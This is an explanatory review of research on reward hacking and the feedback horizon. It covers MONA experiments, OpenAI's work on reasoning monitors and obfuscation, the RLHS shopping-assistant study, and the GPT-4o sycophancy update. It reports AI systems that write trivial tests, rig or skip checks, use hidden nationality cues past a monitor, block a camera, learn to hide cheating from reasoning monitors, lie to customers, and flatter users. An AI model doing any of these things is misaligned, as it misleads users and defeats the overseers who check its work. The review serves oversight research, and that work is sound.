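A MONA agent's performance depends on the overseer's forecasts. Farquhar and colleagues proved that MONA finds the best possible policy if the approval equals the best policy's expected return from the next state onward. If the approval is instead an expert's expected return from that state, the agent does at least as well as the expert and can do better by improving on the expert's choice at each step. However, both proofs are about performance on the specified reward. An overseer who perfectly predicted a flawed reward would approve the first half of a hack, so MONA protects against hacks only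 if the overseer forecasts real usefulness.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a horizon of a given length rules out all longer hacks, because the first half of a hack may look useful in its own right and leave the agent one step away from finishing it. The researchers consider it much less dangerous for an agent to come across a hack by accident than for training to search for one.

### Writing tests, then code

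In all three main experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA received the same reward at each step. They differed only in how far back training assigned credit for a reward.

In the first experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a short Python problem, then wrote a program to solve it. The reward for the program was mainly the share of the model's own tests that it passed. The reward for the tests came mainly from a fixed Flash model, which checked whether each test used a valid input and gave the correct output, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. The researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and trained each method ten times with different random seeds.

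One problem asked for a program that removes consecutive duplicates from a list. After ordinary training, the model wrote repeated tests that used an empty list as input. These tests were valid because the correct output for an empty list is an empty list. The model then wrote a program that returned an empty list for any input.

Ordinary training favored trivial tests because the reward for the tests counted a tenth as much as the reward for the program. Suppose that a thorough set of tests and a trivial one both get full marks, worth 0.1, and that the model's program passes 70% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training then credits the model with 0.8 for writing the thorough tests and 1.1 for writing the trivial ones, while MONA credits it with 0.1 either way.

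Models trained with MONA received a lower training reward than models trained the ordinary way, but they did better on a separate set of high-quality tests. Models in both groups tried the hack during training, so MONA did not succeed merely because its models never came across it.

MONA did not reward coverage either. The model probably tended to write varied tests before this training, and ordinary training weakened that tendency while MONA did not. Simple tests are easier to get right, so the judge's reward might slowly push the model toward them over a long training run, even with MONA.

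The setting was also somewhat artificial. Flash was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement during training. They believe this subtly affected what the model explored and learned.

### Loan decisions under a monitor

In the second experiment, Flash reviewed invented loan applications. It first wrote a summary that was supposed to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan based only on the summary. A fixed Flash model monitored the summary and penalized any direct or indirect reference to nationality. The decision earned +1 if it matched the recorded answer and −1 if it didn't.

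The researchers deliberately biased the recorded answers. They based each answer on whether the applicant's income exceeded their expenses, flipped 30% of the answers at random, then assigned nationalities that matched the final answers perfectly. A model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on the decision, while a model that uses it can reach 1.

In five runs of each method, models with ordinary training earned more reward than a model that ignores nationality could, and models trained with MONA came close to that limit. The monitor penalized almost nothing in either case, with average scores below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then changed only the nationality on each application. This greatly reduced the reward of the models with ordinary training, which shows that their decisions had come to depend on nationality. The change made no difference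 to the models trained with MONA.

One experiment suggests that the monitor's penalty didn't teach the models to hide their use of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues had reversed the sign of the monitor's reward by mistake, so training rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model with ordinary training still didn't mention it, and nationality still influenced its decisions. The researchers think Flash already tended to avoid the subject before this training began, and that this shaped the strategies it tried.

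The researchers also paired the summaries with a frozen decision-maker, a model that no longer learns, to check whether the hack took two steps. Ordinary training first produced a hack that needed little coordination between the summary and the decision, and later a better one that did need coordination.

### A camera that the agent can block

Two-step tasks can't show what happens at intermediate horizons, so the third experiment used a simulated 4×4 grid. The agent is supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the attempt when it detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each step, with a limit of 50 steps. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, the attempt continues and it can push both boxes into the hole. A 5-step intended solution would earn 0.95, while a 15-step hack would earn 1.85.

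To calculate the approval, the researchers took a policy that solves the task as intended and worked out how well it would do from each state. They then computed policies for optimization horizons from 1 to 50 steps. At a horizon of 1, which is MONA, the agent pushed in a single box. As the horizon grew, the hack became more common.

The intermediate horizons add up the actual rewards for a set number of steps and use approval for what comes after. Discounting always leaves a little weight on distant rewards, whereas this method gives them none. Distant rewards can still influence an action indirectly, because each later action has its own horizon, which reaches further ahead. Rewards beyond the first action's horizon can therefore affect how the agent acts later, which changes the rewards within that horizon. Farquhar and colleagues find this effect hard to predict, but expect it to be less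 harmful than optimizing for the distant rewards directly.

The longest safe horizon depends on how complicated the hack is. In a version with four partly transparent boxes, the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be without leading to hacking. A developer usually won't know how complicated the simplest hack is, so the researchers advise a conservative estimate.

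The researchers also added random errors to the approval, with a standard deviation of up to 0.9, nearly the reward for a box. With larger errors, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but the researchers could still find a horizon at which it did so without hacking. Very inaccurate approval was worse than none at preventing the hack, although without any approval the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. An overseer who consistently mistook blocking the camera for progress would be a harder test than one who made random errors.

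The researchers repeated the camera experiment with a neural network and PPO, a policy gradient algorithm. Two of the three ordinary runs learned to hack, while MONA learned the intended behavior. When training started from a policy that always hacked, MONA corrected it in about as many steps as it needed to learn the task from scratch. MONA must therefore change which behavior training rewards, beyond any effect it has on what the agent tries.

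### When the approval comes from consequences

A developer might try to improve the forecasts by playing out the rest of the task. Farquhar and colleagues tried this with loan decisions. A frozen model read each summary and made the decision, and the reward for that decision served as approval for the summary. The decisions again came to depend on nationality, even though training still optimized only one step ahead.

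Hacking returned because the approval now included the later reward. A one-step horizon gives an agent no reason to cooperate with its own future actions, but here the frozen model took the future action and the resulting reward counted immediately. Training therefore favored any summary that led the frozen model to a high-scoring decision, even if a human overseer would not have understood why it worked.

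SDPO's token scores, hindsight feedback from users, and step rewards based on how often restarted attempts succeed all have the same problem. They contain information about the outcome, so shortening the horizon would not provide MONA's protection.

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce the approval, roughly from the safest to one that is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning.

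| Source of the approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts whether the action would help if the overseer finished the task | The agent learns only actions that the overseer could make use of |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | The agent doesn't learn good actions whose value the overseer can't see |
| The overseer asks a better forecaster, such as a prediction market or a research team | The forecaster may foresee a hack and predict a high reward without mentioning the hack |
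| The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the resulting reward | The agent can steer the overseer into completing a hack unknowingly |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Any hack that works in the simulator earns approval |
| The agent finishes the real task, and the overseer calculates the usual return | Training is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

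The researchers expect the second method to be the right choice in many cases, because judging a plan is easier than making one and carrying it out. They regard their main experiments as examples of it. In the two language-model tasks, though, the "overseer" was a model that followed a narrow checklist, and it forecast later usefulness only by checking whether the tests were correct or the summary avoided nationality. These experiments therefore provide little evidence of how well a person could forecast the value of a step in a day-long job.

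With the third method, accurate forecasts can be a problem even if nobody waits for the outcome. In the loan task, traders in a prediction market would profit by noticing that a summary would lead to a high reward, but they would have no reason to tell the overseer that it would do so through nationality. The overseer has to judge whether the action will lead to something good, which is harder to determine than whether it will lead to a high reward.

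### Learning the approval from examples

The approval in the camera experiment came from a policy that already solved the task properly, which a developer wouldn't have for a real job. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried learning the approval from examples instead. One simple statistical classifier estimated the probability that an action belonged to an attempt with the intended behavior, and another estimated the probability that it belonged to a hack. The approval was the first estimate minus the second.

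Heath compared the result with figures that the original researchers had published along with their code.

| Training | Hacking | Intended behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, published run | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with the original approval, published run | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, Heath's best run | 0% | 11.9% |

Heath took the first two rows from the released data and did not repeat the training, so they don't independently confirm the original result. They also show only how often a trained policy hacks, not how often ordinary training produces one that hacks. In the original paper, one of the three ordinary runs never learned to hack.

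The zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety. In about 88% of attempts, the agent neither hacked nor did the task as intended, so it presumably failed. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million for the original, and most configurations were run only once. With more training, the agent might have learned to do the task, to hack, or both.

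The classifiers also had to learn to recognize hacking, which is possible on a grid where a program can count the boxes in the hole. But MONA's main attraction is that it doesn't need an overseer who can recognize hacks. A better test would be to train the approver on people's forecasts of which actions will help, with no examples of the hack.

### Limits that the researchers acknowledge

MONA does not prevent hacks that fit within one step. In the programming task, the model could complete a hack entirely in the second step by writing a program that recognizes each test input and returns the expected output. Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step hacks are usually easier to detect and prevent, and recommend combining MONA with better ways of judging individual steps. Their argument depends on step size, since a large enough step can contain a complete hack.

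An agent trained with MONA also misses good strategies that the overseer can't foresee. The researchers' example is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and later recognized it as brilliant. A human overseer would not have approved it in advance, so an agent trained with MONA would have had great difficulty finding it. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a move that wins is good even if nobody understands it. But when the reward may be wrong, a high-scoring strategy that the overseer doesn't understand may be either a discovery or a hack, and the overseer may be unable to tell which.

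For these reasons, the researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They thought the harm those systems could do was limited, and that developers could still detect most hacks and correct the reward. They advised trying more monitoring first. They saw a use for MONA in special cases where a developer can't tolerate even a low rate of disguised failures and doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all. They also expected it to become more important as agents became more capable.

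They are wary of monitoring when the monitor's verdict becomes part of the reward. They imagine an agent that learns to make money by sending malicious software, and a scanner that catches it. If training penalizes the agent whenever the scanner raises an alarm but still rewards the profit, the agent may learn to evade the scanner. They compare this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which selects for resistant bacteria.

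### Grading the written reasoning

OpenAI researchers tested this concern on the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga et al., 2025) describes two hacks that spread through nearly all the programming tasks while one of OpenAI's most advanced models was being trained. In one, the model ended the program before all the tests had run. In the other, it made the testing software skip tests. The researchers could find both hacks afterward with a simple text search, so they could measure how many instances a monitor had caught.

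The monitor was GPT-4o, a less capable model, with instructions to look for cheating.

| What the monitor read | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and final output | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| The same, plus the written reasoning | 93% | 97% | 95% |

The reasoning helped so much because the model often wrote out its plan explicitly. In one case, it wrote that a real solution would be hard and that it could "fudge" a function so the check always passed. The monitor also found hacks that worked only on particular problems, such as writing placeholder code where the tests were weak.

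Baker and colleagues then added a reasoning monitor's verdict to the reward. They used a less advanced model and let it edit the test files, although they instructed it not to. An attempt counted as cheating if the code passed the edited tests but failed the original ones. When the reward depended only on passing tests, cheating increased steadily, and the model described it so openly in its reasoning that the monitor detected nearly every case.

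Adding the monitor to the reward helped at first. The model became more capable and cheated no more than it would have without the monitor. But with further training, it learned to write innocent-looking reasoning while still cheating at a significant rate. Training would have appeared to work, because more tests passed and the monitor raised fewer alarms. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers may need to accept a "monitorability tax", such as a somewhat less capable model, to leave the reasoning ungraded and useful for detecting misbehavior.

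Google later did something similar by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run, not part of any model Google released, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often hacking-related terms appeared, fell by 61%. But features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

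If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to about 46, roughly four times as many, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The 61% drop in hacking terms is therefore a very misleading measure of how the model's behavior changed. In a comparable run in which the penalty had no access to the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in open discussion, but weaker evidence that it caused the increase in hacking, which training on a flawed reward can produce by itself. Dragan and Popa give the episode as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

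Applying MONA to whole turns probably wouldn't solve this problem. A reasoning model usually thinks and acts within a single turn. If the trainer treats that turn as one step, rewarding a successful hack still reinforces the reasoning that led to it. A trainer could instead treat the reasoning as a separate step and reward it only through an overseer's approval. But the overseer would have to recognize good reasoning without seeing whether it works, and the model could still learn to write reasoning that merely looks good. The trainer also could no longer reward reasoning for leading to results that have been checked, a method DeepSeek and others have used to teach models to reason.

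## User studies and deployed assistants rated on the spot

MONA relies on an overseer's foresight. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, a checklist or a precomputed policy supplied that foresight. Most feedback on real assistants comes from people who rate a reply moments after reading it. The foresight in their ratings depends on what they can see and whether the assistant can mislead them.

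### Teaching simple agents with reward and punishment

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012) studied people who taught simple agents by pressing one key for reward (+1) and another for punishment (−1). A program learned to predict each person's rewards, and the agent chose actions to maximize the predicted total. Knox and Stone varied the discount factor γ.

In one experiment, 42 people recruited online taught a simulated robot to cross a grid to a goal 19 moves away. Each person's robot used one of five discount factors (γ). The robots reached the goal steadily less often as γ rose from 0. The difference between γ = 0 and γ = 0.9 was statistically significant, but the difference between 0 and 0.7 was not.

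A myopic robot (γ = 0) could reach a goal 19 moves away because people rewarded moves in the right direction, so their immediate rewards reflected the foresight it needed. This foresight was easy because everyone could see the whole grid. Farquhar and colleagues cite later research in which human feedback often reflected foresight and resembled an advantage, which lets a trainer look only one step ahead.

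Knox and Stone think larger discount factors failed because people give more reward than punishment. In earlier experiments with Tetris and a simulated car, 45 of 46 people did so, including eight whose Tetris agents couldn't clear ten lines in a game. An agent that adds up future rewards can then get a high return by going in circles. If a loop gives an average reward of 0.5 per step, its return at γ = 0.99 is 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50, while an agent that reaches the goal stops earning reward. At γ = 1 the loop's return is infinite, so no reward for reaching the goal can match it. Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem. They found at least one such loop in 35 of the 42 reward models from the grid experiment.

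They also trained new agents on reward models learned from 19 people who had taught the car to climb a hill. At γ = 1, all 19 models produced the worst possible performance, and at γ = 0.99, 18 did. With every model, the agents collected more predicted reward at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, even though they no longer reached the top.

This argument applies to tasks that end at a goal, and Knox and Stone left open whether it holds for tasks that go on indefinitely. Many conversations with an assistant have a natural end. If training added up the ratings of every turn, an assistant might raise its total by prolonging a pleasant conversation after answering the question.

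### A shopping assistant that pleases its customers

Unlike the people teaching the robot, who could check every move against the grid, customers who ask a shop's assistant about a product often can't check the answer. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulated such a shop to find out what an assistant learns from customers' ratings.

The shop offers three versions of a product. The assistant can see each one's price and eight features, some of which the listing leaves unspecified. The customer has one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television, and has to ask the assistant which products meet it. After the conversation, the customer buys one product or none. The researchers define the customer's true utility as

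- 0 if the customer buys nothing
- −1 if the product doesn't meet the requirement
- the lowest price of any product that meets the requirement, divided by the price paid, if it does

In one example, televisions A ($1,860) and C ($1,438) had 8K resolution, while the listing for B ($1,010) did not state its resolution. Buying C was worth 1, buying A 0.77 and buying B −1. An assistant trained on immediate ratings told the customer that B had 8K resolution, and the customer bought it.

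Llama-3.1-70B, a fairly large language model, simulated the customers during training. Each simulated customer talked to the assistants of two shops and chose the one with the better service. The training data consisted of 10,000 such comparisons. For immediate feedback, the customer chose right after the conversations. For hindsight feedback, the customer first decided what to buy and saw a simulated outcome, then chose. With "partial hindsight", the outcome covered only the product the customer had bought.

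Liang and colleagues trained small assistants on these comparisons with two algorithms, DPO and PPO. DPO learns directly from the comparisons, while PPO takes the usual approach of training against a reward model. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

| Algorithm | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
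| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |

Only a product that fails the requirement scores below zero, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought such a product, yet they were almost perfectly satisfied. Immediate ratings also raised satisfaction and lowered true utility in two other simulations, of assistants recommending restaurants and online courses.

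Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to the immediate rating's dependence on what the customer believes about the product, which the assistant can change by lying. The simulated outcome comes from a separate prompt that can leave out the conversation, so a lie doesn't improve it. The simulator doesn't have to be very accurate. When the small assistant model simulated the outcomes in place of Llama-3.1-70B, true utility after PPO was 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from immediate ratings.

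The simulation does have to run long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that if a rater sees N steps of consequences, the difference in value between two options can be wrong by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ · R / (1 − γ)

where R is the gap between the highest and lowest possible reward per step. With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, the bound is 3.1 for 10 steps and 0.05 for 50. One step is enough to find out whether a television has 8K resolution. For a career decision, someone would have to simulate years, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a model may not capture long chains of causes.

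Partial hindsight also allowed a subtler kind of deception. In one case, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, one at $950 and one at $770, but the assistant said only the $950 model did. The customer bought it. A simulated outcome would have confirmed that the racks were adjustable, but the customer would never have learned about the cheaper model.

### What human customers noticed

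Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with two versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained with DPO on immediate feedback and the other on partial hindsight. Each person had an assigned requirement, asked the assistant about it, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service from 1 to 5, and buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone then rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

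| Training feedback | First rating | Second rating | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Partial hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The two assistants received nearly the same first ratings. A company comparing them by satisfaction right after the conversation would have found no difference, or a slight advantage for the one that misled its customers. That assistant's first ratings did not correlate significantly with true utility.

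The participants spent none of their own money, and the study took about five minutes. They gave their second ratings after learning the true facts about the product, so the study tests whether hindsight training makes an assistant more useful, but not whether simulated outcomes resemble real ones. In a separate check of the simulated customers, Llama-3.1-70B agreed with the majority of 30 people on which shop was better in all ten scenarios.

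Training in the shop also affected how Llama-3-8B did on unrelated tests.

| Test | Before training | Immediate feedback | Partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrustLLM, accuracy on hallucination tasks | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| TrustLLM, shift in answers toward users' preferences (lower is better) | 0.685 | 0.700 | 0.667 |
| TrustLLM, refusal to reveal private data | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| HaluEval, spotting false answers to questions | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

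Hindsight training improved every score, though some gains were tiny. The score for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, barely changed (second row). On HaluEval, which tests for hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), the harm from immediate feedback was much larger than the benefit of hindsight training.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar problem with ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. On April 24 and 25, 2025, a Thursday and Friday, it released an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In response, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

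In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of two explanations it published, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promised to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily.

The second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), appeared on May 2 and describes the training. OpenAI scores each response with several reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

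Before the launch, evaluations on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good. In A/B tests, which compare versions by giving them to different users, the small group with the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and launched the model based on the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision.

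The episode is therefore evidence against one kind of immediate rating, not against all short-horizon feedback. OpenAI describes all its reward signals as ways to rate a response, so the signal that had restrained sycophancy was probably short-horizon too. The expert testers also formed their doubts without waiting months for consequences, but they had more experience of how the model should behave than a user who clicks a button.

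*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (Willison, 2025), a blog post named after OpenAI's, finds OpenAI's first explanation thin and compares the second to a good report on a service outage. Willison was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not used the thumbs data this way before. The two explanations are hard to reconcile on this point, because the first describes learning from thumbs ratings as part of OpenAI's normal training, while the second presents the signal as new. OpenAI may have used the ratings in some other way earlier.

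OpenAI is the best source on what it changed and why it launched the update, and its admission that it overrode its own testers is credible because it is embarrassing. Its explanation of the cause is much weaker evidence. OpenAI calls it an early assessment, gives no measurements of sycophancy and reports no experiment that removed the thumbs signal but kept the other changes. Outsiders can't run that experiment, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), which compares OpenAI's statements with its actions, had to rely on public reports.

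The accounts also do not explain how OpenAI would measure long-term satisfaction. The process changes in the second include tests for sycophancy, more weight for expert testers and an optional early trial for users, but no measure of how people fare months later. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, links to a relevant randomized trial that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had already conducted on the psychological and social effects of chatbots. OpenAI acknowledged on May 2 that its work on emotional reliance was not yet part of the launch process.

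### Predicting late outcomes from early measures

A developer can't wait six months before every launch, but it can try to predict the six-month result. Economists have a method for this called the surrogate index, which Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) set out formally in *The Surrogate Index*. The method uses an experiment to find how a treatment, such as a new version of an assistant, changes several early measures. It then uses older records, which don't show who received the treatment, to find how those measures relate to the late outcome.

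The index is the late outcome Y that the older records predict for someone with early measures S and background X:

index(S, X) = E[Y | S, X]

The estimated long-term effect is the average index of people who received the treatment minus that of comparable people who didn't. In the simplest case, this means multiplying the effect on each early measure by its weight in the prediction and adding up the results.

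Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training program in California. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and predicted them using data from three other sites. Their prediction, based on employment, earnings and welfare records from the first six quarters, came close to the program's effect on employment over nine years.

The method requires that the experiment compare similar people and that early measures predict the late outcome equally well in both sets of data. Its key condition is surrogacy, which means that the treatment affects the late outcome only through the early measures:

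Y ⊥ W | S, X

Here W is the treatment, and the formula means that once S and X are known, W gives no further information about Y. Two users with the same background who gave the same ratings should do equally well later, whichever assistant they used.

Athey and colleagues give an example in which clicks wrongly predict purchases. Clicks on informative advertisements predict purchases because the people who click are interested in the product. Clickbait also draws clicks from people who aren't interested, so an index based on clicks predicts purchases that never happen. Athey and colleagues suggest adding measures, such as time spent on the seller's website, to reduce the error.

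A flattering assistant can break the condition in the same way. Suppose that in older records, for each additional percentage point of replies a user liked, the user's decisions were half a point more likely to turn out well. An update raises the share of liked replies by 4 points, so the index predicts a 2-point gain in good decisions. But if the extra likes come from flattery, decisions don't improve, and if users also act on bad advice, the true effect might be a 3-point loss. Statisticians call this reversal the surrogate paradox.

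Liang and colleagues' human study comes close to demonstrating the failure. First ratings had almost the same average and spread for both assistants, so an index based only on those ratings would have predicted almost the same true utility for both, but the actual values were −0.16 and 0.43. An index that also included whether buyers returned the product would have shown much of the difference.

A developer can't detect this problem from the two data sets alone, because neither contains both the treatment and the late outcome, so it has to run at least some experiments to the end. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) reached this conclusion in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, after a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Their main example is a change to a ranking algorithm, but they note that chatbot developers may have a similar problem when they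 adjust a model or its instructions.

The experts thought that short-term and long-term effects rarely point in opposite directions, and Netflix's records support this view. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used 14 days of data to predict results at day 63, and reached the same statistical conclusion as the actual day-63 results about 95% of the time. The method was worse at finding improvements, with recall of 79% and 65% on changes that Netflix would have launched based on the day-63 results.

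But content quality is one area where reversals do happen, and flattery is more like low-quality content than like most product changes. Sigerson and colleagues describe a Facebook experiment that left out some quality signals, including one against clickbait. After a month, the affected users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. YouTube instead ranked "trashy" videos lower. Watch time fell by 0.5% in three weeks, recovered within three months, and then exceeded the comparison group's.

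Companies also end obviously bad experiments early, so they have few long records of harmful changes to learn from. An index can also fail once developers optimize it. One expert gave the example of a platform that finds a link between activity on day 7 and day 60, then sends everyone a notification every seven days. The notifications raise day-7 activity without producing whatever made it a predictor of day-60 activity.

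Training on a surrogate index can still be better than training on raw early results. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a policy based on a surrogate index detectably beat existing practice over 18 months, while one that aimed directly at one to six months of revenue did not. But the long-term outcome in that study was revenue, and the platforms at the workshop also mostly wanted to predict business results such as daily users. A person may return every day to an assistant that flatters them, so even a perfect forecast of retention could favor sycophancy.

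### Whether raters should see the consequences

Liang and colleagues want raters to see consequences before they judge. In a direct reply, Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA can't prevent sycophancy, because an assistant can flatter someone in a single reply. But they argue that hindsight feedback brings back multi-step reward hacking, as it did when they played out loan decisions. They prefer foresight feedback combined with scalable oversight, meaning methods that help people judge work they couldn't judge well unaided.

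The two sides are concerned with different things an assistant can influence. Hindsight removes the reward for misleading a customer about a television, because the assistant can't change the television's resolution. In the database job, though, the assistant can rig the checker and so change the evidence. A separate simulator doesn't fully solve this, because training still favors actions that score well only through the simulator's mistakes.

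Liang and colleagues' experiments also change two things at once, because raters with hindsight both judge later and know more about the product. The experiments did not compare them with raters who saw the product listing before the purchase, who could have caught the false claim about 8K resolution immediately. Showing raters the listing is the kind of help Farquhar and colleagues have in mind, and it might have removed much of the benefit of waiting.

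The case for hindsight is stronger for short pieces of advice when no such listing exists, the result arrives soon and someone other than the assistant records it. After a restaurant recommendation, for example, the diner finds out what the food is like. The case for foresight is stronger for long jobs where the assistant writes the tests, keeps the records or controls what the reviewer sees, as long as the reviewer can recognize useful work in advance.

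Long-term satisfaction is difficult for both approaches. An assistant that someone talks to every day for six months may influence their final opinion of it, so hindsight no longer provides an independent judgment. If a developer uses that final rating to reward early replies, training also optimizes over six months and can favor replies that make users dependent or easier to please. Uesato and colleagues had pointed out that rating each action separately avoids this incentive. OpenAI could reduce the risk by using long-term satisfaction to decide whether to launch a model, but not in the reward. The measure would then affect training only through the company's occasional decisions, though the incentive would gradually return if the company kept revising its models until satisfaction rose.

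## Arguments about competitiveness and long-term goals

Researchers were debating foresight and hindsight before there were capable assistants to test them on. Much of the debate is about whether a system trained on short-term judgments could be competitive with one trained on results. The rest is about safety, and people have often confused what training rewards with the goals the trained system develops.

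### Approval instead of goals

In 2014, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed an alternative to machines that pursue goals. An agent, Arthur, estimates how highly an overseer, Hugh, would rate each possible action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Results affect Arthur's choice only because Hugh rates an action higher if he expects better consequences from it.

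The ratings must reflect how much is at stake. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing but believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and all others 0, Arthur will drive across, because crossing is 99% likely to be the best action. Arthur will take another route only if it expects a very low rating for driving onto a bridge that collapses.

Christiano expected mistakes in this design to be fairly harmless. A machine with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error from its users. But if the overseer, Hugh, rates actions carelessly, the agent, Arthur, merely works carelessly, and Hugh can notice and correct it. However, Arthur acts only on ideas that look good to both of them. In chess, it would play the moves Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the best ones. To address this, Christiano proposed starting with simple agents and overseers,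 then strengthening both together.

Ought, the organization behind the AI research assistant Elicit, argued in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022) that people often trust work because they understand how it was done, not because they have seen similar work succeed. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it. For some of the tasks Ought most wanted AI to help with, such as forecasting decades ahead, setting policy and doing theoretical research, nobody can collect enough outcomes to train on, but people can demonstrate and grade the steps. Ought also argued that a system trained without outcome measures can't learn to game them. Such a system can still learn to game the grades for its steps, as the model trained with PURE did by merging its whole answer into one step.

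Ought conceded that training a whole system on its final results nearly always does better on any single metric, and that research on vision and language had moved toward such training. It hoped that step-based systems could remain step-based by rejecting changes that made their parts harder to understand. A commenter asked why the people maintaining such a system would add that rule while under pressure to improve the metric. In mathematics and coding, developers have since mostly chosen outcome rewards.

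Long-range forecasting, Ought's leading example, is also harder to teach with short-horizon feedback than Ought's argument suggests. In *Recursive forecasting*, a proposal from the AI safety group Redwood Research, Arun imagines a model in 2032 whose developers always rewarded it soon after it answered. They could check forecasts against events only when the events came within about a month. A reward model graded longer-range forecasts on how good they looked. The model's one-month forecasts are better than those of the best human forecasters, but its three-month election forecast is polished and poor, even on points where its record suggests it should have done better.

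Arun proposes a chain of forecasts instead. In August, the model predicts its September forecast, which will predict its October forecast, which will predict the result of the November election. The developers reward each forecast within a month, based on how close it came to the next forecast or, for the last one, to the election result. If the model can foresee a mistake in a later forecast, it will have an incentive to avoid that mistake when it makes that forecast, so the best strategy at every step is to predict the actual result.

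This resembles temporal difference learning, in which a learner adjusts its value estimate for one state toward its estimate for the next. Arun presents no experiments and acknowledges several weaknesses. If the model predicts that its later forecasts will be biased, that bias can build up along the chain, and a published forecast can influence the event it predicts. The method also needs a trustworthy result at the end. A 30-year forecast in monthly steps would have 360 links, and the model would have to predict that someone will still check the last one.

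### How much the overseer has to know

In 2020, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued against training agents only on approval for their next action. His first objection was that the overseer would have to know in advance why each action will help. An overseer who judges outcomes only has to recognize a good one, and training then identifies which actions led to it. For example, AlphaGo's designers could write a simple program to detect a win. Ngo estimated that they would have taken years or decades longer if they had needed to understand the value of each move.

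Ordinary jobs raise the same difficulty. When an agent sends an email, an overseer giving immediate approval must decide at once whether the email was good. With a longer optimization horizon, the overseer can give zero reward at first, then reward or penalize the agent when the reply arrives. Ngo accepted that overseers need some foresight because they can't wait for the results of plans that take decades, but he saw no reason to give up the results that do arrive in time.

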